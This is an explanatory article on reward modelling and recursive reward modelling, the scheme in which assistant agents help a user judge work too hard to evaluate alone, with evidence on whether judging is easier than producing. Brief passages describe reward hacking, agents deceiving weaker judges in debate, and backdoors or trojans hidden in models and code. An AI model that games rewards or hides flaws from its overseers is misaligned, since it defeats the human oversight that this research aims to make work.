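# Recursive reward modelling and the training of agents on tasks their users cannot solve

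## What is reward modelling, and where does it stop working?

Reward modelling trains an AI system on a learned estimate of what a person wants from it. The person gives feedback on what the system produces, a second model learns to predict that feedback as a score, and the system is trained to score highly. The method became familiar through large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, set it out as a research programme and proposed an extension, recursive reward modelling, for work that the person cannot judge alone. In this extension, AI systems that have already learned simpler tasks help the person judge.

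The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An *agent* is the AI system in training. At each step it takes an action (such as a motor movement or a keystroke) and receives an observation (such as a camera image or the text on a screen). Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. A *reward* is a single number that indicates how well things are going, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The *outcome* is the result of the agent's actions, such as a finished essay or a tidied room. The *user* is the person whose intentions the agent should carry out and whose feedback trains it, although in practice companies often pay contractors to give the feedback.

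A computer game's score provides a ready-made reward, but ordering food, answering emails and running a business have no score, as Leike and colleagues point out, and the objective exists only in the user's head. A hand-written reward function that captures most of what the user wants can still reward behaviour the user would hate. A *reward model* is instead learned from the user's feedback. It is usually a neural network that takes an outcome, or a piece of one, and returns a score. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what the agent should achieve, which the user teaches, from how to achieve it, which the agent learns through reinforcement learning.

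### Learning a score from comparisons

Users can give feedback in several forms, including demonstrations and numerical ratings, but the form that became popular is choosing between two outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, used comparisons because people gave them consistently much more easily than they gave consistent scores. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy towards higher reward, as predicted by a reward model. From time to time, a person sees two one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The reward model keeps updating to fit all the choices so far.

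Choices have to become scores somehow, and for this they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the reward model's score for outcome a, and r(b) for its score for outcome b. Then:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose one clip shows a robot leaving the ground and starting to turn, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.5. In the other clip the robot falls on its side, and the score is 0.5. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that the user will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If the user chooses it, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the user chooses the fall instead, the penalty is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice. The reward model learns to minimise the sum of these penalties over all the recorded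 comparisons.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about a 95% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates who will win. To allow for mistakes, they also assume that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however bad the worse clip is.

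The formula can only express preferences that fit on a single scale. If a user prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to look at alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, treats the formula as a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

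Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. The reward model scores every step so that people need to look at only a small part. Christiano and colleagues put that part at less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put it at around 0.1% in *Learning through human feedback*.

### Tasks the user can do, can only judge, or cannot judge

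The discussion so far assumes that the user can tell a better outcome from a worse one. That depends on the task, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether the user can do this.

A user can do some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and an agent can learn these by copying the user. There are other tasks the user cannot do but can judge, because they recognise a good result when they see one. The user cannot judge a third kind of task, because the behaviour may be too hard to follow without help, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

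The same task can fall under different headings for different people. A specialist may be able to judge a proof that a beginner cannot. People can also judge more with help, so "cannot judge" here always means "cannot judge alone".

The standard example of a task the user can only judge is a backflip. Christiano and colleagues wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. Demonstrating this would have meant choosing the forces at the robot's joints from moment to moment, for a body unlike a human one, but a person can tell in a few seconds which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The agent started with random movements and learned the behaviour from about 900 such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours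 of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

The backflip is weak evidence that an untrained person could have taught the same thing, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves. There was also no official score for backflips, so readers have to judge the success from the videos. The same paper provides firmer evidence from eight standard simulated robotics tasks with known reward functions. The agents were never given the true reward, but with 700 human comparisons per task, mostly from contractors, they performed almost as well as agents trained directly on it.

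These experiments are small by current standards. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports training an agent to do a double backflip from 300 human answers, using a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed at the same task, presumably because a single frame doesn't show how many rotations came before it. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model, took about 50,000 comparisons, a figure that *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls moderate and achievable.

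### Why judging reaches further than showing

An agent that learns by imitation is trained to copy the user's actions, so if training goes perfectly, it acts as the user would. It can do slightly better where the user makes random mistakes, since these average out over many demonstrations, but Irving and colleagues see no other way for it to outperform its training data. If the user always makes the same mistake, the agent will make it too.

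Judging outcomes sets no such target. The user only has to rank what the agent has already done, without naming the right action, and during reinforcement learning the agent can try far more variations than any person would think of. If one of them produces an outcome that the user ranks above all earlier ones, training shifts the policy toward that behaviour, even if the user doesn't know how the agent achieved it.

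Leike and colleagues explain the difference between demonstrating a task and judging its outcome through *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result, such as which of two hundred moves won a game of Go. A teacher who judges outcomes can leave this problem to the learning algorithm, but one who demonstrates must already know the answer, at least roughly. The driving game Enduro is a modest example. An agent learning by trial and error from the game's own score made slow progress, because random steering seldom gets past another car. Leike, Martic and Legg report that when people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, the agent eventually reached superhuman results.

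But people's ability to judge is also limited. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes two levels of capability, a lower one that people can teach by demonstration and a higher but still finite one that they can teach by evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that its algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. In the game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level with real human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect this was because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. The judges may well have understood this children's arcade game and still been unable to tell, from a second or two of play, which clip was better.

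### Five reasons why judgement fails

Leike and colleagues list five reasons why a user might be unable to evaluate an outcome directly:

- The domain may be extremely technical. Their example is x86 machine code, the raw instructions that the processor of an ordinary PC executes. Very few people can read it well enough to see what a program does.
- It may be highly complex, like a corporate computer network or a folded protein. Someone can understand each part and still miss what the parts do together.
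- It may be very high-dimensional. The internal activations of a neural network are an enormous collection of numbers, and looking at them one by one reveals very little.
- The effects may come late. If someone introduces a new gene into an existing ecosystem, the damage might appear long after the agent needed its feedback.
- The domain may be unfamiliar to people in some other way, a catch-all for which they offer no example.

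These failures have different causes. Expertise would help with machine code. A large network is more a problem of attention, since even an expert cannot take all of it in. Waiting would in principle solve the problem of late effects, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers that option for economic policy. One could look at growth over several years, but an agent that needs many rounds of feedback would learn from it very slowly. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives the security of a large computer network and the design of a transit system as other examples.

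Better pay or more time would fix some of the errors that human judges make, but not all of them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. They class the inability to evaluate difficult work as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time checked a model's summaries of text passages and missed over half of the critical errors, and a study in which people overlooked security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. So the tasks that users cannot judge include quite ordinary ones. OpenAI gives two more examples, finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay.

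The reward model learns about what the user wants only through what the user approves of. If people reliably prefer a confident essay with a hidden error to a hesitant one with no error, a perfectly trained reward model will give the confident essay the higher score. More comparisons of the same sort will only make the model reproduce this mistake more exactly, and reinforcement learning can then exploit it. This is an instance of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted.

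Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected RLHF to start failing when agents attempt tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably. AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that agents can attempt, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. In his July 2024 talk, he thought that paid evaluators could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, but he was referring to single answers from the chatbots of the time.

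### The two assumptions

Leike and colleagues rest their programme on two assumptions, and they say plainly that its success is not guaranteed.

The first assumption is that a model can learn the user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. They base this partly on the everyday observation that most people manage to learn what others want. Given enough labelled examples, machine learning has also done well with concepts that nobody can define crisply, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They concede that such models can fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, but regard these as relevant difficulties rather than refutations. The assumption depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" high, since they also say that the agent's behaviour may depend on the reward model in a very fragile way.

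The second assumption is that, for many tasks people want solved, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it can have a formal meaning from the theory of computation. Leike and colleagues note that when the outcome is a bare yes or no, checking it may take as much work as answering the question. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

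If the second assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves, as with the backflip. But some outcomes may still be too hard for users to judge. Judging the security of a corporate network, for example, may be much easier than securing it and still be far too hard for one person. Ordinary reward modelling does not work in such cases. Recursive reward modelling is an attempt to handle them by training other agents to do part of the judging.

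## How does recursive reward modelling build from simple tasks to harder ones?

Recursive reward modelling repeats ordinary reward modelling in a series of steps, each called a *level* of the recursion. At every level after the first, the user judges the new agent's outcomes with help from the agent trained at the previous level. Leike and colleagues number the agents from 1. An *assistant* is an agent that helps the user judge another agent's outcomes.

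### The procedure, level by level

At level 1, the user judges agent 1's outcomes without help, and ordinary reward modelling trains agent 1 on these judgements. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, therefore describes RLHF as recursive reward modelling without the deep recursion.

At level 2, agent 2 attempts a task whose outcomes the user cannot reliably judge alone, so agent 1 helps the user judge each one. Leike and colleagues suggest that agent 1 could find relevant background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret what is going on inside agent 2, or solve smaller problems that the user has separated out. A reward model learns from the user's assisted judgements, and its scores train agent 2. At level 3, agent 2 helps the user judge agent 3, and in general agent k−1 helps the user judge agent k.

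Most agents in the chain never do the user's original job. If there are three levels, only agent 3 does that job. Agent 2 helps the user judge agent 3's work, and agent 1 helps the user judge agent 2's help.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the reward into a formula that shows where the assistants come in:

R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1})

Here R_i is the reward at step i, S_i is the state of the environment at that step, M is the reward model, and the Ds are the feedback collected so far. A process, G, produces the feedback from the agent's past behaviour and the user's preferences. Earlier agents are part of G, and the formula for the reward stays the same at every level, so an assistant affects the next agent only through the feedback it helps to produce.

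### Dividing up the judging

Suppose agent 2 writes a plan for moving a hospital into a new building, and agent 1 names the most serious weakness it can find in the plan. The user judges whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, and this judgement trains agent 1. The user also judges how good the plan is, given the weakness, and this trains agent 2. Leike and colleagues describe the same double evaluation in general terms, as part of an analogy with formal logic.

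Agent 2 does the whole task, and the user divides up the judging. Agent 1 helps with the judging and doesn't write any of the plan. This is easy to get wrong because the more familiar way to use helpers is to give each of them a piece of the task.

To set up such a system, the user would start from the final task and work down. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gives the example of an agent that designs a computer chip. The design is too complicated for even an expert to understand fully, but the user still knows which properties matter, such as how many calculations the chip does per second and how it handles heat. The user assigns one assistant to each property. An assistant might write a document about the chip's thermal properties, or report how the chip would do on a benchmark if someone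 built it.

If the thermal document is also too hard to judge, the user asks what would make it a good document and assigns further assistants to those points. The division stops at tasks that the user can do or judge directly. Training then starts with those tasks and works up. With several assistants at each level, the chain becomes a tree, and Leike stressed that it needs a bottom level where a person can look at what is going on and give feedback.

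Consulting the whole tree about everything the chip designer does would take far too long, so a single reward model learns to predict what the people and assistants in the tree would conclude. The chip designer then trains on that model's scores.

In the interview, Leike said that the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". One obstacle was finding a test task that was too hard to judge directly but easy enough for the agents of 2019. He suggested chess, with the rules for who has won hidden from the system. An amateur may struggle to see quickly whether a position is checkmate, and an assistant could help by colouring the squares under threat. But he didn't think chess would be ideal, because machine learning systems could already play it and he saw easier ways to study how agents cope with mistaken feedback.

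### What assistance could save on a novel

Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Judging its work takes a lot of effort because the user has to read the whole book. An assistant could extract the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. They argue that each of these tasks is strictly simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. Most educated people could do them.

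Suppose a user reads 250 words a minute and has to compare pairs of 100,000-word novels. Reading each pair takes 800 minutes, or a little over 13 hours. If training needs 5,000 comparisons, the user needs about 67,000 hours without help, which is 37 years of full-time reading at 1,800 hours a year. If assistants reduce each comparison to 20 minutes, the total falls to about 1,700 hours, or less than one working year.

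Training the assistants takes time too. The user can't tell whether a plot summary is faithful without knowing the plot, so suppose the user reads 100 novels in full, which takes 667 hours. The user then makes 5,000 comparisons for each of four assistants, at 5 minutes per comparison, which takes another 1,667 hours. The whole project takes about 4,000 hours, roughly a seventeenth of the time it would take without assistants, and the user can reuse the assistants to train the next agent that writes novels. The figure of 5,000 is invented and on the low side. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* reports about 50,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, and making that many comparisons of novels without assistants would take about 670,000 hours.

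All of this assumes that a judgement after 20 minutes of assisted reading is as good as one after 13 hours of reading the books, which arithmetic can't establish. If the best thing about a novel is a joke that builds over 300 pages, competent reports on its plot, spelling, characters and prose might all leave it out.

### A research paper and a company

Most readers could judge a novel if they had the time, so the assistants in that example mainly save labour. In Leike and colleagues' other example, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper, which also takes expertise to judge. This was hypothetical in 2018, but AI systems now do research. A second agent reviews the paper, checking whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the text reports the results accurately, and whether the work is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues argue that writing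 an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but that assessing one is often much easier, and peer reviewers do it routinely.

But peer reviewers are usually experts, and the user may not be. A user who can't follow the paper's statistics also can't tell whether a review of them is good. The reviewing agent would then need an assistant at the level below, perhaps one that reruns the analysis and reports which numbers don't match. Recursion is needed here because a single layer of help would only move the problem from the paper to the review.

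Leike and colleagues also compare the method to a company. Each manager only has to evaluate their direct reports, with help from other teams, and adjusts the reports' salaries accordingly. Managers are in turn evaluated on how well their teams perform, and so on up to the chief executive. The user takes part at every level, teaching employees to do their jobs, teaching managers to evaluate them, and giving the chief executive instructions. If everyone is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve, or even evaluate in a short time.

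The analogy shows how judgements can build on one another, and how the user can influence a large organisation without checking everything in it. It is less helpful for understanding what the user divides up, because companies split the work as well as the evaluation, while the user splits only the evaluation. A reader who takes the analogy literally will end up with a different method.

### One agent after another, or all together

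The simplest approach is to finish training agent 1 before starting on agent 2. Leike and colleagues call this conceptually clearer, but suspect that training all the agents jointly would make more sense in practice, because each would then learn from the right kind of examples. For example, an assistant that learned to criticise clumsy plans may be of little help once the planner improves and its mistakes become subtler. In joint training, the assistant keeps practising on the current planner's plans.

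The agents can share weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, or they can be copies of one agent playing different roles in an adversarial game. If they share weights, what the model learns about good plans while writing them may help it criticise them. But if the planner doesn't understand some kind of risk, a critic with the same weights is presumably unlikely to point it out.

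The user does a smaller share of the judging at each level. In the invented example, the user's 20 minutes are 2.5% of the time an unaided comparison would take. Leike and colleagues describe the user's feedback as increasingly leveraged, and expect it to become more abstract or coarse-grained. Someone who starts by checking whether a summary gets the ending right may later only compare one report with another. Leike and colleagues expect users to hand over the details once they trust the assistants to handle them competently, so how quickly users can move to harder tasks depends partly on how quickly they can find out whether that trust is justified.

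### Conditions for the climb

Leike and colleagues' discussion contains four conditions that have to hold if the procedure is to reach general tasks from simple ones:

- **Each assistance task is simpler and narrower than the task it serves.** Checking a novel's grammar meets this condition. An assistant whose job was to say how the novel ought to have been written would not, because its task would be about as hard as the author's.
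- **The judging covers every aspect that matters.** If nobody assesses some aspect of the outcome, the new agent might push it in any direction, including one the user would dislike.
- **Errors stay bounded.** Assistants make mistakes, and these must not lead to ever larger mistakes further up.
- **Each agent is aligned.** Reward modelling has to produce an agent that does what the user intends. Even a correct reward model doesn't guarantee this, since the agent may not learn to do well by it.

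Someone also has to decide how to divide the evaluation. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he pictured human experts writing these divisions by hand, and thought that a recursion three or five levels deep could probably handle a lot of tasks. Eventually a task would be so far beyond people that they would not know how to divide its evaluation. Proposing a division could then itself become a task for recursive reward modelling, with one agent suggesting a division and another pointing out what it omits. Leike considered this very far off.

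Some subjects may have no bottom level. Leike's example was moral philosophy, where firm facts and empirical evidence are hard to get. A user can judge whether a book on ethics is novel and interesting, and whether it makes intuitive sense. But real progress in ethics might require users to change their own values in the right direction, and he did not know a good way to evaluate such changes.

### The argument by induction

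If the conditions hold, they support an argument that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned. Leike and colleagues compare it to a proof by induction, which is how mathematicians show that a statement is true of every whole number. They prove it for 1, and then prove that if it is true of any number it is also true of the next. The paper only mentions the analogy, but the full argument would go roughly like this:

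1. The user can judge agent 1's outcomes without help. Reward modelling turns accurate judgements into an aligned agent, so agent 1 is aligned.
2. Suppose agent k−1 is aligned and good at its job. It then gives the user honest and competent help. If that help covers everything that matters, the user judges agent k accurately, and reward modelling produces an aligned agent k.
3. Agent 2 is therefore aligned, which makes agent 3 aligned, and so on up the hierarchy.

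These steps depend on an unstated requirement that assistance tasks get simpler. This ensures that the chain of assistants eventually reaches one whose work the user can judge alone. That assistant is agent 1, and the process cannot start without it.

The argument is weakest at the second step. Induction works when exactly the same statement carries over from each number to the next. A real agent k−1 would be only approximately aligned, so the user's judgements would be slightly off, and agent k might be slightly worse than agent k−1. Even if each agent is provably almost as good as the one before, the tenth could be much worse than the first, which is why the condition on errors matters. Leike and colleagues leave as an important open question whether mistakes accumulate or training can be set up to dampen them.

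### How it differs from imitation and from debate

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, is closely related to recursive reward modelling. In the version that uses imitation, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing these to copies of a model. Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. One can ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops store them, and then combine the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that model for harder questions. The person splits the task and the model learns to reproduce what the person and the copies would have said, whereas in recursive reward modelling the agent can find its own way to an outcome and the user only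 has to judge that outcome. Leike and colleagues think that imitating expert reasoning could make agents easier to understand and trust, but that it may not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether the task is easier to judge than to do. They use "iterated amplification" as a general name that covers both methods.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, two copies of an agent take turns making short statements about a question. The user reads the transcript and picks the copy whose statements were the most true and useful. One copy's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The central assumption is that the agent finds it easier to tell the truth than to lie. Leike and colleagues wanted evidence on whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether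 people can judge well when the debaters are more skilled than them at persuasion and deception. The hospital example comes close to a short debate if agent 1 gains whenever the plan fails. But an assistant in recursive reward modelling does not have to be an opponent and may just summarise or look things up, and the outcome can be a sequence of actions in the world instead of an answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate reduces reward hacking when an AI model provides the feedback, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker judge to reward a stronger model's answers.

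### Later descriptions of the method

Some later summaries differ from the 2018 proposal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which a higher-level model supervises each reward model, with human judgement as the final basis. In the original, a person judges an agent with help from the level below. The summary is closer to the original when it adds that the method delegates parts of the judgement to learned evaluators. It also calls it premature to rank the method against debate for agents in commercial use.

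*AI Alignment* gives the original procedure but numbers the agents from 0. It also describes the method as reward learning on an "amplified version" of the agent. That description fits the variant where all the agents are copies of one model, but not the basic version, where the agents are separate. Its main example is an agent that plans a city with the help of another agent "specifically for traffic planning", whose work further agents assess. If the traffic agent plans the traffic, the user has split the task between two agents. In the original method, the city planner would produce the whole plan, including the traffic, and the assistant would help the user judge the traffic part.

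*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification as two ways to break hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. This description fits recursive reward modelling well, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification more precisely, as combining answers to easier subquestions.

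The word "recursive" is also used for agents that delegate to copies of themselves. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a single policy learns to split a task into subtasks, solve them and evaluate the results. It learns to evaluate by checking its own scoring criteria against verified outcomes, so the method needs tasks whose outcomes someone can verify. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose outcomes the user cannot verify alone.

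## Is judging a result easier than producing it?

Recursive reward modelling relies at every level on a result being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues count judging as easier if it takes less labour, requires fewer insights or has lower computational complexity, and it can be easier in one of these senses but not another. Checking a long calculation line by line may take as long as doing it, but the checker doesn't have to come up with the method. A short proof takes minutes to read but may be incomprehensible to someone without a degree in mathematics. The labour required limits how many judgements a user can make, while a lack of insight or expertise can stop them from making any.

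### A round trip through 20 cities

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has the most exact version of the assumption. Suppose a salesperson wants to visit 20 cities and return to the start, travelling at most 3,000 kilometres. The starting city and the direction of travel don't affect the length, so there are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer trying a billion tours per second would need almost two years to go through them all. But anyone can check whether a proposed tour is short enough by adding up its 20 distances and making sure that every city appears once.

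The class P contains the yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of these cities of at most 3,000 kilometres?" is in NP, and the tour itself is the proof. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P. If they are right, checking a proof for those problems is easier than finding one, in the sense that only the checking can always be done in polynomial time.

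This supports the assumption less than it seems to. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they do, the difference concerns how quickly the time needed for the worst cases grows as inputs get larger, and a particular case may still be manageable. An algorithm from 1962 can settle any 20-city question in roughly 400 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. NP is also defined to include only problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, so we can't infer from it how common such problems are among the things people want done. No comparable check would establish that a novel is good, for example.

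A small change to a claim can also make it much harder to check. If the salesperson claims that the tour is the *shortest* one, adding up 20 distances is no longer enough, because the judge has to rule out every alternative. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly check that it works properly. A quick check can show that the photos load, but it is much harder to check whether the site leaks passwords, because that depends on everything an attacker might try.

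### Games, products and jobs

Leike's fullest defence of the assumption is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, and it relies mostly on everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match or a game of StarCraft, although few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working. Leike argues that if this evaluation carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that evaluated their employees would lose out to those that didn't.

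These examples are real, but they come from a biased sample. Leike notes that any game worth watching must be easy to follow, so the assumption holds for spectator sports, but they are poor evidence about anything else. Markets likewise work best for products that buyers can judge. Leike notes that buyers can't judge nutritional supplements, because testing a pill's contents takes expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. The argument about jobs shows that companies can afford their evaluations and benefit from them. It doesn't show how accurate the evaluations are, and Leike doesn't claim they are perfect.

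### What peer review shows

Peer review is the best of Leike's examples because someone has measured it. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers spending three hours each), so judging takes roughly an eightieth of the labour. He adds that when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time, and on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation 94% of the time. He calls this agreement much higher than the 70–80% among people who rated outputs for OpenAI, although 77% falls inside that range.

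The figures appear to come from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) and agreed on the other 77%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 65%. The 77% includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and without those the agreement is 73%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other.

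The 94% agreement rate is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the agreement was on papers that neither set of committees recommended for an oral or spotlight presentation. The committees recommended 29 papers for one set of copies and 25 for the other, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the disagreement was just 8% lower than random selection would have produced.

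Some of the disagreement is harmless. In 48% of responses to a follow-up survey, senior reviewers described the paper as borderline, with no real dispute between the committees. But in other cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since two committees can overlook the same error. Studies that plant errors test reviewers' accuracy more directly. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a medical journal asked 607 reviewers to assess reports of clinical trials to which researchers had added nine major errors, and the reviewers found 2.6 of them on average. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the same study, depending on the report.

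Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for errors in 2,500 AI papers that had already passed peer review. Their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, flagged an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Most were minor, but 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret the results. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the checker missed 40% of the errors they had planted, so the true number may well be higher.

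Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran an earlier version of the two-committee experiment in 2014. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that reviewers' scores were a poor guide to later citations among high-scoring papers, but did correlate with citations among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, that is a problem for reward modelling, because training pushes an agent towards the top of the scale, where the judgements would be least informative.

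Peer review, then, is evidence only that 12 hours of expert work can produce a better-than-chance verdict on something that took 1,000 hours. Leike claims only that the assumption holds for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The planted errors suggest that reaching a *reliable* verdict on whether a paper is correct would take far more than three hours per reviewer, but how many more is unknown.

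### When judging is harder

For some tasks, judging a result is harder than producing it. The simplest case is a yes-or-no answer. An agent can declare a drug safe in one word, but checking that answer means investigating the drug. Leike's own exceptions include signatures, which take a second to write but are hard to authenticate, and hashed images. A hash function turns a file into a string of apparently random characters, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can hash a photograph of a dog, but someone who sees only the string can't tell that it came from a dog.

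His example from programming is closer to what agents do. If users worry that an agent's code might contain a trojan (hidden malicious code), they have to review it before running it, even though running it is the most convenient way to find out what it does. Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He also warns about outcomes that someone has designed to deceive. For instance, someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. An evaluator who didn't know about this trick would see nothing wrong in the training code.

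In several of these cases the producer has a choice that the judge lacks. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. A program that recognises such strings has to handle any string it is given, while a program that generates them may be free to stick to easy ones, unless it has to express a particular meaning, in which case its task can be as hard as recognition or harder. An honest programmer can likewise choose to write code that is simple enough to check, but a dishonest one can hide a single flaw anywhere in the code, so the reviewer has to check all of it.

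The user has two defences. One is to get help, because confirming a specific bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, as Leike argued in his talk on supervising hard tasks. The other is to reject anything too convoluted to judge. This rewards the agent for producing work that people can check, although the user will also reject some good work. Rejection doesn't help with a well-hidden flaw, because the user doesn't know they missed anything.

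### Whether an explanation restores the advantage

Leike and colleagues suggest that users who ask a yes/no question also ask for an explanation, and sometimes this works perfectly. If an agent claims that a tour of at most 3,000 kilometres exists, the user can ask for the tour and check its length. If it claims that a string is the hash of a picture of a dog, the user can ask for the picture, hash it and compare the result with the string.

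A "no" is harder to check than a "yes". To show that no tour is short enough, an agent has to somehow rule out all 6 × 10^16 of them. Nobody knows a general way to write short, quickly checkable proofs of such claims, and most complexity theorists suspect that none exists. "This program has no security holes" and "this plan has no serious side effects" are also claims that something doesn't exist.

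The agent may also be unable to explain itself. Leike discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes extremely well and uses this to design a drug, but can't say why the drug works. People could run trials, but those wouldn't reveal side effects that take decades to appear. He accepts that recursive reward modelling would work badly here unless there is enough margin for safety to train on real-world outcomes. For cases where an agent relies on an intuition without evidence, his answer is to discard the work, even if it is correct, and he concedes that this could be costly. (Whether arguments can be too tangled for anyone to check, even with help, is a separate difficulty known as obfuscated arguments.)

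An explanation can be wrong and still read well. Researchers can measure how often judges believe such explanations, at least when the judges are language models.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to judge and its ability to produce the *generation-verification gap*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by letting a model make n attempts at a problem and then having a verifier select one of them. The gap is positive if

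accuracy of the selected answer > accuracy of a single attempt

On three test datasets, the gap was positive when the "verifier" selected the most common of 32 answers. This procedure doesn't involve reading or evaluating any solution, so a positive gap under this definition doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at judging.

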